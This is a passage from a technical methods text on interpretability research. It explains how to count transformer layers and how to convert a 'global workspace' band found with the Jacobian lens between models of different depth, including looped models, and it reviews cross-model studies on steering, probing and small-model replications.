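If a researcher finds a direction in entry 12 of the hidden states and removes it from the output of layer 12, the removal comes one layer too late, because entry 12 records the stream before that layer. To check the indexing, the researcher can add a large vector to the output of layer 11 and confirm that entry 12 is the first to change.

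If an intervention removes a layer's update f(h), the layer's number is enough to identify where the intervention acts. If it edits the residual stream, the paper also has to state whether the edit applies to h, which enters the layer, or h′, which leaves it.

Papers also differ in what they divide by. The 33 hidden states run from 0 to 32, so dividing by L = 32 puts the embeddings at 0 and the final output at 1. The layers themselves run from 0 to 31, so dividing by L − 1 = 31 puts the first layer at 0 and the last at 1. At a relative depth of p, the two conventions differ by

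pL − p(L − 1) = p

layers. This is never more than one layer, and it is largest near the output. Together, these differences can still shift a band by two or three layers, which is about 2% of a 126-layer model but up to a quarter of a 12-layer one.

Some errors don't come from how layers are counted. A researcher who tried to reproduce one of Anthropic's introspection experiments in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct injected concepts at layer 84 of 126 and reported this as about 64% depth. The correct figure is 66.7%, and counting from 1 or dividing by 125 changes it by less than one percentage point. Converting 64% back into a layer number gives layer 81. The error did not affect the conclusion, because the model also failed to meet the experiment's criteria at layers 70, 90 and 100. Readers could notice the error only because the researcher reported the layer number and the total as well as the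 percentage.

### A band from L38 to L92

The workspace band, which earlier examples placed in two Gemma models, comes from research at Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduce the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ they compute

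J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

over token positions and 1,000 prompts. This matrix approximates how a small change at layer ℓ affects the stream at the end of the network. Multiplying an activation by it and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranking of words.

In roughly the first third of the network, these rankings were mostly noise. In the middle, the same concept often stayed at the top from one token to the next, and in the last few layers the rankings switched to the predicted next word. Several measures changed at about the same depths, and the paper places the workspace between "~L38" and "~L92".

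Layer labels such as L38 are percentages of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers, relabelled from 0 to 100, and describe L38 as about a third of the way through the model. Their labels, such as 33, 38, 54, 58, 62 and 92, fit a scale of 24 equal steps, on which L38 is 9/24 (37.5%) and L92 is 22/24 (91.7%). One step is about 2.5 layers in a 62-layer model, so the band's edges can't be more precise than that. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that sampling the layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are.

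L38 and L92 can't be used as literal layer numbers in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It has 32 layers, according to the model card of jspace, an open replication of the J-lens, so its layers are numbered 0 to 31. Indexing layer 38 raises an error, but a Python slice such as layers[38:93] returns an empty list with no error. An intervention on that slice changes nothing, and the researcher may record an effect of zero for the band.

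The mistake is harder to notice in deeper models. In a 62-layer model, the same slice returns layers 38 to 61, which omits the first 14 layers of the correct band and adds the four layers after it. A 126-layer model has all the layers from 38 to 92, but they cover about 30% to 73% of its depth instead of 38% to 92%.

The table below converts the band by multiplying 0.38 and 0.92 by L or by L − 1. The last two columns use L and include both end layers in the band.

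| Layers in the model | Band, using L | Band, using L − 1 | Width | Layers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5–11 | 4–10 | 7 | 5 and 0 |
| 32 | 12–29 | 12–29 | 18 | 12 and 2 |
| 48 | 18–44 | 18–43 | 27 | 18 and 3 |
| 62 | 24–57 | 23–56 | 34 | 24 and 4 |
| 126 | 48–116 | 48–115 | 69 | 48 and 9 |

*A Bag of Concepts?* uses layers 24 and 57 as the edges in the 62-layer Gemma-3-27B-IT, which matches multiplying by L. The lower edge also depends on the paper's rounding of 37.5 to 38, since 0.375 × 62 is 23.25, which rounds to 23. The 0-to-100 scale is compatible with either L or L − 1, because its zero could be the embeddings or the output of the first layer. A difference of one layer is within the spacing of the original measurements, so it isn't evidence about where the workspace is, but anyone replicating the study still needs to know which layers it used.

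The choice matters more in a 12-layer model. Multiplying by L extends the band to layer 11, the last one, so the band doesn't exclude the final layers, where the rankings switch to the next word. A patch in this band could simply copy the donor prompt's output, as may have happened in Oh and Attie's last window. Multiplying by L − 1 leaves one layer after the band.

It is also unclear whether such a small model has a workspace. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the J-lens with the older logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to an intermediate layer. The J-lens was worse at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers and reached about 5 to 38 only in the last two. This is weak evidence against a workspace, because Gurnee and colleagues also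 found the J-lens worse than other lenses at predicting the next token in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They value it for revealing intermediate concepts and leave open whether smaller models have a comparable workspace.

Other studies don't always use the converted band. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* starts the band at layer 6 of the 48-layer Gemma-3-12B, while the conversion starts it at layer 18; both end it at layer 44. For the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B, *A Bag of Concepts?* tested layers as late as 59 as part of the workspace, while *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* used only layers 24 to 48. Kawada and Kellis used layers 19 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the conversion gives 12 to 29. Two papers can therefore report on "the workspace" of the same model after intervening on quite different layers.

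### Testing the workspace band in parts

The converted band covers 54% of the depth before rounding. Rounding the two edges shortens the distance between them by at most one layer, and counting both end layers adds one back, so the width is always at least 0.54L. Since that is more than half the depth, no model has room for a separate control window of equal width.

Some of the narrower versions allow a control. Kawada and Kellis's band is 12 layers wide and has 19 layers before it. The Qwen band from 24 to 48 is one layer too wide, because it has 25 layers and only 24 before it. If the study had meant to exclude layer 48, as a Python range would, layers 0 to 23 would form a control of the right width.

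A researcher can also test part of the band. Gurnee and colleagues ablated L38 to L54, which they call the first third of the workspace, to study how the model describes its experiences. In Gemma-3-27B, this range becomes layers 24 to 33, a window of ten layers. Two more windows of that width fit inside the band, at layers 34 to 43 and 44 to 53. Two others fit before it, at layers 4 to 13 and 14 to 23, leaving out the first four layers of Gemma-3-27B.

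If all three windows inside the band had a higher specificity S than both windows outside it, the result would support the claim but could easily be due to chance. There are ten ways to choose which two of five windows score lowest, so a random order would produce this pattern one time in ten. Both outside windows also come before the band, so an effect that grew towards the output would give the same result. The four layers after the band are too few for a ten-layer control there.

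The choice of intervention matters in the early windows because the J-lens detects almost nothing there. Gurnee and colleagues say those layers may hold no content of this kind, or the lens may be unable to read it. In either case, removing the strongest J-lens directions from layers 4 to 13 might have little effect. Zeroing whole updates avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the lens.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the lower edge without using the lens. They blended the input vectors of two country names in different proportions and measured which country the resulting activation was closer to. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the blend. From about L38, it switched abruptly between the two countries. This supports the lower edge, but the switch stayed sharp in all later layers, so the experiment doesn't locate an upper edge. It also only measured activations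 and didn't test whether those layers matter more than others for a task.

The paper's broader ablation experiments don't compare equal windows either. They removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position at three strengths (light, medium and heavy), which differ in the range of layers covered. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning to near zero but left most ordinary text prediction intact, which is good evidence that the effect is specific. However, comparing the three strengths can't separate the effect of the number of layers from the effect of their location. The random-direction control can't separate them either, because it used only the medium range.

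### The same share of a deeper network

A band with a fixed relative width contains more layers in a deeper model. An eighth of the depth is four layers out of 32 and ten out of 80. If a researcher adds a steering vector of length 5 at every layer in the band, the total added can reach 20 in the first model and 50 in the second, provided the layers in between leave the added vectors unchanged. Dividing the vector's length by the number of layers in the band keeps the total the same in both models.

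Removing a direction doesn't accumulate in this way. After the first removal, each later one takes out only what the layers in between have written back. Zeroing updates is harder to compare across models, because the researcher zeroes ten updates in the deeper model instead of four. That may be fair if each of its layers does a smaller share of the computation, but the number of layers alone can't establish this. Within each model, the band and its controls have equal widths, so they can still be compared. Comparing contrasts between models is riskier. A contrast of 1.5 nats in one model may not mean stronger localisation than 0.6 nats in another.

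The number of possible controls depends on whether the researcher fixes the fraction of the depth that a window covers or its number of layers. If each window covers an eighth of the depth, any model has only eight non-overlapping windows, so a test that ranks one band against the other seven can't give a p-value below 1/8. The 80-layer model has more starting positions for a window (71 instead of 29), but its neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers. Keeping the width at four layers would give this model 20 non-overlapping windows and allow a p-value of 1/20, but each window would cover only 5% of the network, so the test would address a narrower claim than the original.

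Conversions to and from shallow models are also coarse. An eighth of 12 layers is 1.5 layers, and rounding to one or two makes the window cover 8% or 17% of the depth. One layer of a 12-layer model corresponds to about five layers of a 62-layer model, so a claim about layer 5 of the small model becomes a claim about roughly layers 26 to 30 of the large one, and no calculation can narrow that to a single layer.

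### Layers that run more than once

In a looped transformer, a layer doesn't have a single depth. Ouro-2.6B, one of the models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, has 48 layers and runs the whole stack four times, for 192 steps in total. The paper numbers these steps

v = 48 · loop + layer,

with both loops and layers counted from 0. Layer 24 therefore runs at steps 24, 72, 120 and 168, which are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% of the way through the computation.

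Converting the workspace band across all 192 steps gives steps 73 to 177, a single stretch from the second loop to the fourth. This doesn't account for the model's repeated loops. The paper uses a band at layers 24 to 40 in every loop, and found more workspace content per layer inside that band than outside it in all four. Converting within one 48-layer loop gives layers 18 to 44, which is closer to the paper's band but still ten layers wider.

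Recording activations is also error-prone, because a standard recorder keeps only the values from the last loop and gives no warning. An intervention attached to layer 24 can run four times when the researcher intended it to run once.

The choice of loops affects the result as much as the choice of layers. The paper tested this by swapping one concept for another in the middle of a computation, such as one country for another, and checking whether the answer changed to match. The swap succeeded in 38% of 192 trials when made in the bands of the last three loops, compared with 21%, 29% and 25% when made in only the second, third or fourth loop. After a swap in the second loop alone, later loops often recomputed the original answer. By the fourth loop, the original answer was often too well established for one swap to change it. A control window in such a model therefore needs the intervention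 in the same loops and the same number of layers as the band.

In a looped model, a window can also wrap around from the last layer to the first, which would make no sense in an ordinary transformer. Layers 41 to 47 of one loop feed into layers 0 to 9 of the next, so together they form a consecutive window of 17 layers, as wide as the band. This window may still be a poor control because it includes the end of a loop, and Ouro's training makes the model convert its state into a form close to output words at the end of every loop.

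Huginn-0125, another looped model in the paper, doesn't have a fixed total depth because the user can choose how many times its core repeats. It runs two layers once, a core of four layers repeatedly, and two final layers once. With 16 repetitions this makes 68 steps, and the fourth repetition ends 26% of the way through. With 32 repetitions, it ends only 14% of the way through.

The study found no fixed workspace band in Huginn. A lens fitted to the end of one repetition could read concepts only in the one or two repetitions before it. On a question about the capital of "the country famous for sushi", a lens fitted to the fourth repetition ranked "Tokyo" first in repetitions 2 and 3, while the lens fitted to the end of the model did so in repetitions 14 and 15. Either lens alone would have shown a clear band, but the band's location would have depended on where the lens was fitted.

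Swapping a concept in the last of three windows worked as well as swapping it in all three, while swapping it in the second-to-last window alone succeeded in only 3% of trials. A swap in an earlier window may fail simply because the model has time to undo it, rather than because the last window is special. Huginn feeds an encoding of its input back into the core at every repetition and recomputes concepts from it. When the researchers replaced this encoding partway through, the old answer faded within about two repetitions.

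## Does the same function sit at the same relative depth in different models?

Converting a band by relative depth assumes that a function found a third of the way through one model is also about a third of the way through another. This is plausible because both models start from the same kind of text and end with a prediction of the next token. A deeper model may take more and smaller steps between the text and the prediction. But it could also finish the same steps in the same number of layers and use the remaining layers for something else. A function at layer 12 of a 32-layer model would then also be at layer 12 of an 80-layer model, and its relative depth would fall from 38% to 15%.

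The narrower the band, the more accurate the assumption has to be. If a band covers a fraction ω of the depth and the function has moved by a fraction δ, the converted band still contains a share

max(0, 1 − δ/ω)

of the right layers. For a band of four layers out of 32, ω is 0.125, so a shift of 0.05 leaves 60% of the right layers and a shift of 0.125 leaves none. The workspace band, with an ω of 0.54, would still contain 77% of the right layers after the larger shift.

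### Shallow and deep models of one family

The most direct evidence for relative depth comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They compared two Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map f to predict the larger model's residual stream h_l from the smaller model's stream h_m on the same text, and measured the relative error

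‖h_l − f(h_m)‖ / ‖h_l‖.

Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, but layers at the same relative depth generally matched best. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a stretched version of the smaller one than a model that does entirely new computations.

This result comes from one pair of models in one family, and some of the match is expected anyway, because both streams start by representing the current token and end by predicting the next one. If the stream changes gradually in between, the best matches will fall at roughly the same relative depths even if a particular function has moved by several layers. A single feature may occupy only a few directions among thousands, so moving it would hardly change the error.

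*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) studied Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. According to a summary in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), it found that the share of their depth the models use does not differ systematically with size. This result describes the residual stream as a whole, not any one feature.

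Curth and colleagues ran a narrower test in which they gave models short family stories, such as one where Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, and asked how Elizabeth is related to Michael. They applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt. In every model, from families including GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama, words for family relations became highly probable roughly two-thirds of the way through the layers. The exact depth was consistent within families but differed between them, with Phi-4 the earliest and the Qwen2.5 models the latest. This supports using relative depth to convert layer positions between models in the same family, and more roughly between families. However, the result only shows where the answer becomes readable, not where the model computes it.

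The depth also varied within a single model. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Two models may therefore seem to differ in depth only because the prompts are harder for one of them.

Models can also agree for reasons unrelated to the function being tested. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half changed the stream much less, relative to its size, than layers in the first half, and that skipping these later layers had little effect on predictions for later tokens. If other models share this profile, ablations may do most of their damage in the first half of every model. To show that the function sits at the same relative depth, the specificity S, and not just the target loss, has to peak at the same relative depth in each model.

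### Five vision-language models

The vision-language study *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* reports depths that can be compared within and between model families. It selected the attention heads that best pointed to a named object or part in a sketch, and recorded the layer where these heads most often occurred. Each reported depth is the layer number divided by L − 1, where L is the number of layers, so readers can work out the layer numbers in the table from the depths.

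| Model | Base language model | Layers | Most common layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4V-7B | Vicuna | 32 | 11 | 0.355 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna | 40 | 16 | 0.410 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna | 32 | 14 | 0.452 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | DeepSeek | 30 | 16 | 0.552 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | DeepSeek | 24 | 14 | 0.609 |

The standard deviation of relative depth is 0.049 among the Vicuna models and 0.040 among the DeepSeek models, while the family averages are 0.175 apart. That gap is 5.6 layers in a 32-layer model and 14 layers in an 80-layer one, so a four-layer band from one family, placed at the same relative depth in the other, would miss the function's layers completely. The paper concludes that the location depends on the base language model, not the number of parameters.

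Even within a family, the error in converting a band from one model to another is typically larger than the standard deviation of 0.049, because both models can differ from the family average. The typical difference between two models is √2 × 0.049, or about 0.07, which is more than half the width of a four-layer band in a 32-layer model. The two Vicuna models that differ most (by 0.097) both have 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and the same kind of image encoder, so the number of layers cannot explain the difference.

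The layer numbers also vary less across the five models than the relative depths do, with a standard deviation of about two layers, compared with about three when the relative depths are converted into layers. LLaVA-1.5-13B and DeepSeek-VL-7B share layer 16. LLaVA-1.5-7B and DeepSeek-VL-1.3B share layer 14, but converting the relative depth from the first to the second would have given layer 10. Five models are too few to establish that layer numbers are the better scale, but they don't support using relative depth to match layers between model families.

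The two families also use different image encoders, so the gap may not come from the language models. The study ablated heads rather than windows of layers, and only in LLaVA-1.5-13B. Removing the three most often selected heads lowered the margin for the right answer by 0.118, compared with 0.010 for other heads in the same layers. Because both sets of heads came from the same layers, this comparison doesn't test whether those layers matter more than others.

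### A converted window against the model's own

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a converted window with one chosen separately for each model. They wanted to predict when rewording a multiple-choice question would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Their predictor uses the model's margin for the right answer before the rewording, how far the rewording moves the residual stream at the start of a window, and the ratio by which this distance grows or shrinks across the window.

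The selected windows were layers 52 to 54 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 38 to 45 of 60 in Gemma 4 31B. Scaled to Gemma's 60 layers, the Qwen window becomes layers 49 to 51, which don't overlap with Gemma's own window. In two tests of transfer between models, the predictor scored 0.811 and 0.891 with Qwen's relative window, and 0.900 and 0.943 with each model's own window. The score is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance.

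The converted window did worse in both tests, but the comparison favours the models' own windows, because Hu and colleagues had chosen them using earlier results on the same kind of failure. The converted window's fairly high scores are also weak evidence that it was in the right place, because the answer margin, which doesn't depend on the window, reached 0.869 by itself in one analysis of Qwen.

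### The same steering methods in 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison between model families. It tested three steering methods that earlier studies had tried on only a few models. One of them, DoLa, contrasts a model's next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, assuming that factual answers gain probability gradually with depth. With the best settings, DoLa raised accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 26% to 32% in Llama 1 7B. It also helped Pythia 6.9B slightly, but of the other eight models, five didn't change and three got worse. This is probably because right and wrong answers both gained probability suddenly, at the same layer, so the earlier layers contributed little.

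The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. To make a function vector, researchers average the output of each selected attention head over prompts with examples, then sum the averages. They add this vector to the residual stream at one layer. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer, taken while the model processes a prompt with examples. It replaces the stream at the same layer when the model processes a prompt without them. Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods at every layer on 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms and capitals, in up to 36 models from 14 families.

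With the best layer, strength and number of heads, function vectors reached 90% of five-shot accuracy in 52% of the combinations of model and task. Task vectors did so in 35%. In 24% of the combinations, function vectors didn't reach even half of five-shot accuracy. The search covered every layer, so converting depth incorrectly between models can't explain these failures. Where the methods worked, the best layer varied widely across models and tasks. Task vectors often worked well at their best layer but poorly on average, so a layer chosen by converting depth from another model could easily have been the wrong one.

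Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' layer and head counts, vocabulary sizes and other design features, and found no clear pattern that explained the differences. Some of the variation in the best layer is probably noise, because they tested function vectors on 50 word pairs per task, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about seven points. Their results are stronger evidence that an intervention can fail in a new model than that the function sits at a different relative depth there.

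### The depth that a method reports

Two models can also seem to differ because researchers measured them differently. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, trained probes at every layer of 25 fairly small text models. The best layer was early in 61.1% of runs when the probes used the average of all token vectors, but late in 66.8% when they used only the CLS token, which many models use to summarise the text. Two papers could therefore report best layers a third of the depth apart for identical models if one used averages and the other used the CLS token.

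The best layer may score barely higher than many others. In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probe scores for each of three concepts varied by at most 0.04 across layers from three-eighths of the depth upward. For sentiment in Llama, choosing the best layer on a different part of the data moved it from 14 to 16, though the scores differed by only 0.002. Comparing the range of good layers is therefore safer than comparing the peaks.

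*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) argues that models from different families represent behaviours in similar directions, but it doesn't assume that they do so at the same relative depth. In each of five models, it tests layers from one-eighth to seven-eighths of the way through and picks the layer whose directions agree best with those of the other families. This is a reasonable way to find comparable layers, but because the layers are chosen for their agreement, the result overstates how well the directions would agree at a fixed relative depth.

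### The workspace in small models

An independent replication looked for the workspace in five small models. It fitted a J-lens to each model and tested it on 90 two-step questions, in which the model has to find an unstated concept on the way to the answer. In the earlier question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, that concept is Japan. For the questions each model answered correctly, the replication tested whether the lens could read the concept in the middle third of the network, and whether swapping the concept for another changed the answer to match.

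| | GPT-2, 124M | GPT-2, 355M | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 90 | 7 | 15 | 8 | 28 | 37 |
| Concept readable | 5 of 7 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 26 of 37 |
| Swap changed the answer | 0 of 7 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 8 (38%) | 11 of 28 (39%) | 18 of 37 (49%) |
| Variation along lens directions, relative to chance | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.97 | 2.14 | 2.00 |

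All 22 of GPT-2's swaps failed, which is unlikely to be bad luck. If swaps worked 38% of the time, the probability of 22 independent failures would be 0.62²², or about 0.00003. Low ability doesn't explain the failures either, since Qwen3-0.6B answered only eight questions correctly and three of its swaps still worked. The replication attributes the difference to modern pretraining. However, the data, architecture and tokenizer all changed between GPT-2 and Qwen3, and comparing two families can't separate their effects.

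Such a failure after carrying a band to a new model doesn't by itself show that the feature is absent, because the band may be wrong. In the smaller GPT-2, the middle third is layers 4 to 7 of 12, while the converted workspace band continues almost to the end of the network. If the model uses the concept only in later layers, a swap confined to the middle third might not last long enough to have an effect, even though the lens can read the concept there.

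The J-lens may also be the wrong tool for GPT-2. A swap replaces one lens direction with another, and in GPT-2 the lens directions captured no more of the activations' variation than chance, so an edit along them may miss what the later layers read. The separate replication that found the J-lens worse than the logit lens in GPT-2 small also suggests that the J-lens may be a poor fit for this model. The J-lens is meant to capture words the model may produce later, but it was worse than the logit lens at predicting each of the next five tokens, by 8 to 9 nats. Fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. In the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to about 7.3 for the furthest. The logit lens works unusually well in GPT-2, so this comparison doesn't prove that the J-lens reads nothing there. The replication also made no interventions,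 so it tested only the lens and can't show whether GPT-2 has a workspace.

Finally, GPT-2 may not use the concept at all. It could answer "Tokyo" because the word often appears near "sushi", and represent Japan only as a by-product. Swapping Japan for another country in any layer would then leave the answer unchanged.

Patching the whole residual stream would help separate these explanations, because it doesn't rely on the lens. The donor prompt could ask for the currency of the country famous for pizza. If the patch carries the country over, the model should answer the target question about a capital with "Rome", which is not the donor's own answer. If this works in the window where the lens swap failed, that would suggest the lens swap was at fault. Success in a different window would suggest that the original band was wrong. If the patch fails everywhere, but the same procedure works for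 a feature that GPT-2 is known to use, the more likely explanation is that GPT-2 lacks the feature being tested.

### Testing a band in a new model

A researcher can use the converted band as a hypothesis about the new model and look for the band independently at the same time.

1. Convert the band and record the result, including the numbering and rounding, before running any intervention in the new model.
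2. Check that the new model can do both tasks, estimate any directions again from its own activations, and run a positive control.
3. Divide the prompts into discovery data and held-out data. On the discovery data, slide a window of the converted width across all admissible positions, choose the one with the highest S, and note how many others come close.
4. On the held-out data, measure S for the converted band, for the newly located band and for control windows that overlap neither.
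5. Report the shift, δ = (s_new − s_conv)/L′, where s_new and s_conv are the first layers of the two bands and L′ is the number of layers in the new model. Repeating the search on resampled discovery prompts gives an interval for δ.

Suppose layers 12 to 15 of a 32-layer model again convert to layers 30 to 39 of an 80-layer model, but the search on discovery data finds layers 38 to 47. The researcher decided beforehand that a band must exceed every control by 0.5 nats. The held-out results below are invented.

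| Window | S, in nats |
|---|---|
| Layers 30–39 (converted band) | 0.5 |
| Layers 38–47 (newly located band) | 1.3 |
| Layers 10–19 (control) | 0.1 |
| Layers 20–29 (control) | 0.3 |
| Layers 48–57 (control) | 0.4 |
| Layers 58–67 (control) | 0.2 |

The converted band exceeds the best control by only 0.1 nats and fails the test, while the new band exceeds it by 0.9 and passes. The feature seems to depend on one region of the new model, but that region starts eight layers later than predicted, a shift of 0.10 in relative depth. If the researcher had tested only the converted band and used layers 40 to 49 as a control, that control would have contained eight of the ten layers in the new band. It would probably have exceeded the converted band, and the feature would have appeared to have no clear location.

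The two bands need different statistics. The converted band's rank among the controls gives a valid p-value, though with only four controls it can't be lower than 1/5. The new band was selected by searching the whole network, so its rank means little even on held-out prompts, and the evidence has to come from the size of its lead over the controls.

If both bands pass and hardly overlap, the feature probably depends on a wider region than originally claimed. If neither passes, the researcher should recheck the positive control before concluding that the feature has no particular location in the new model.

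A researcher with results from several models can also compare relative depth with other rules, such as keeping the layer number the same. In the invented example, that rule would have started the band at layer 12, which is 26 layers too early. Relative depth gave a closer prediction, even though the band it predicted failed the test.
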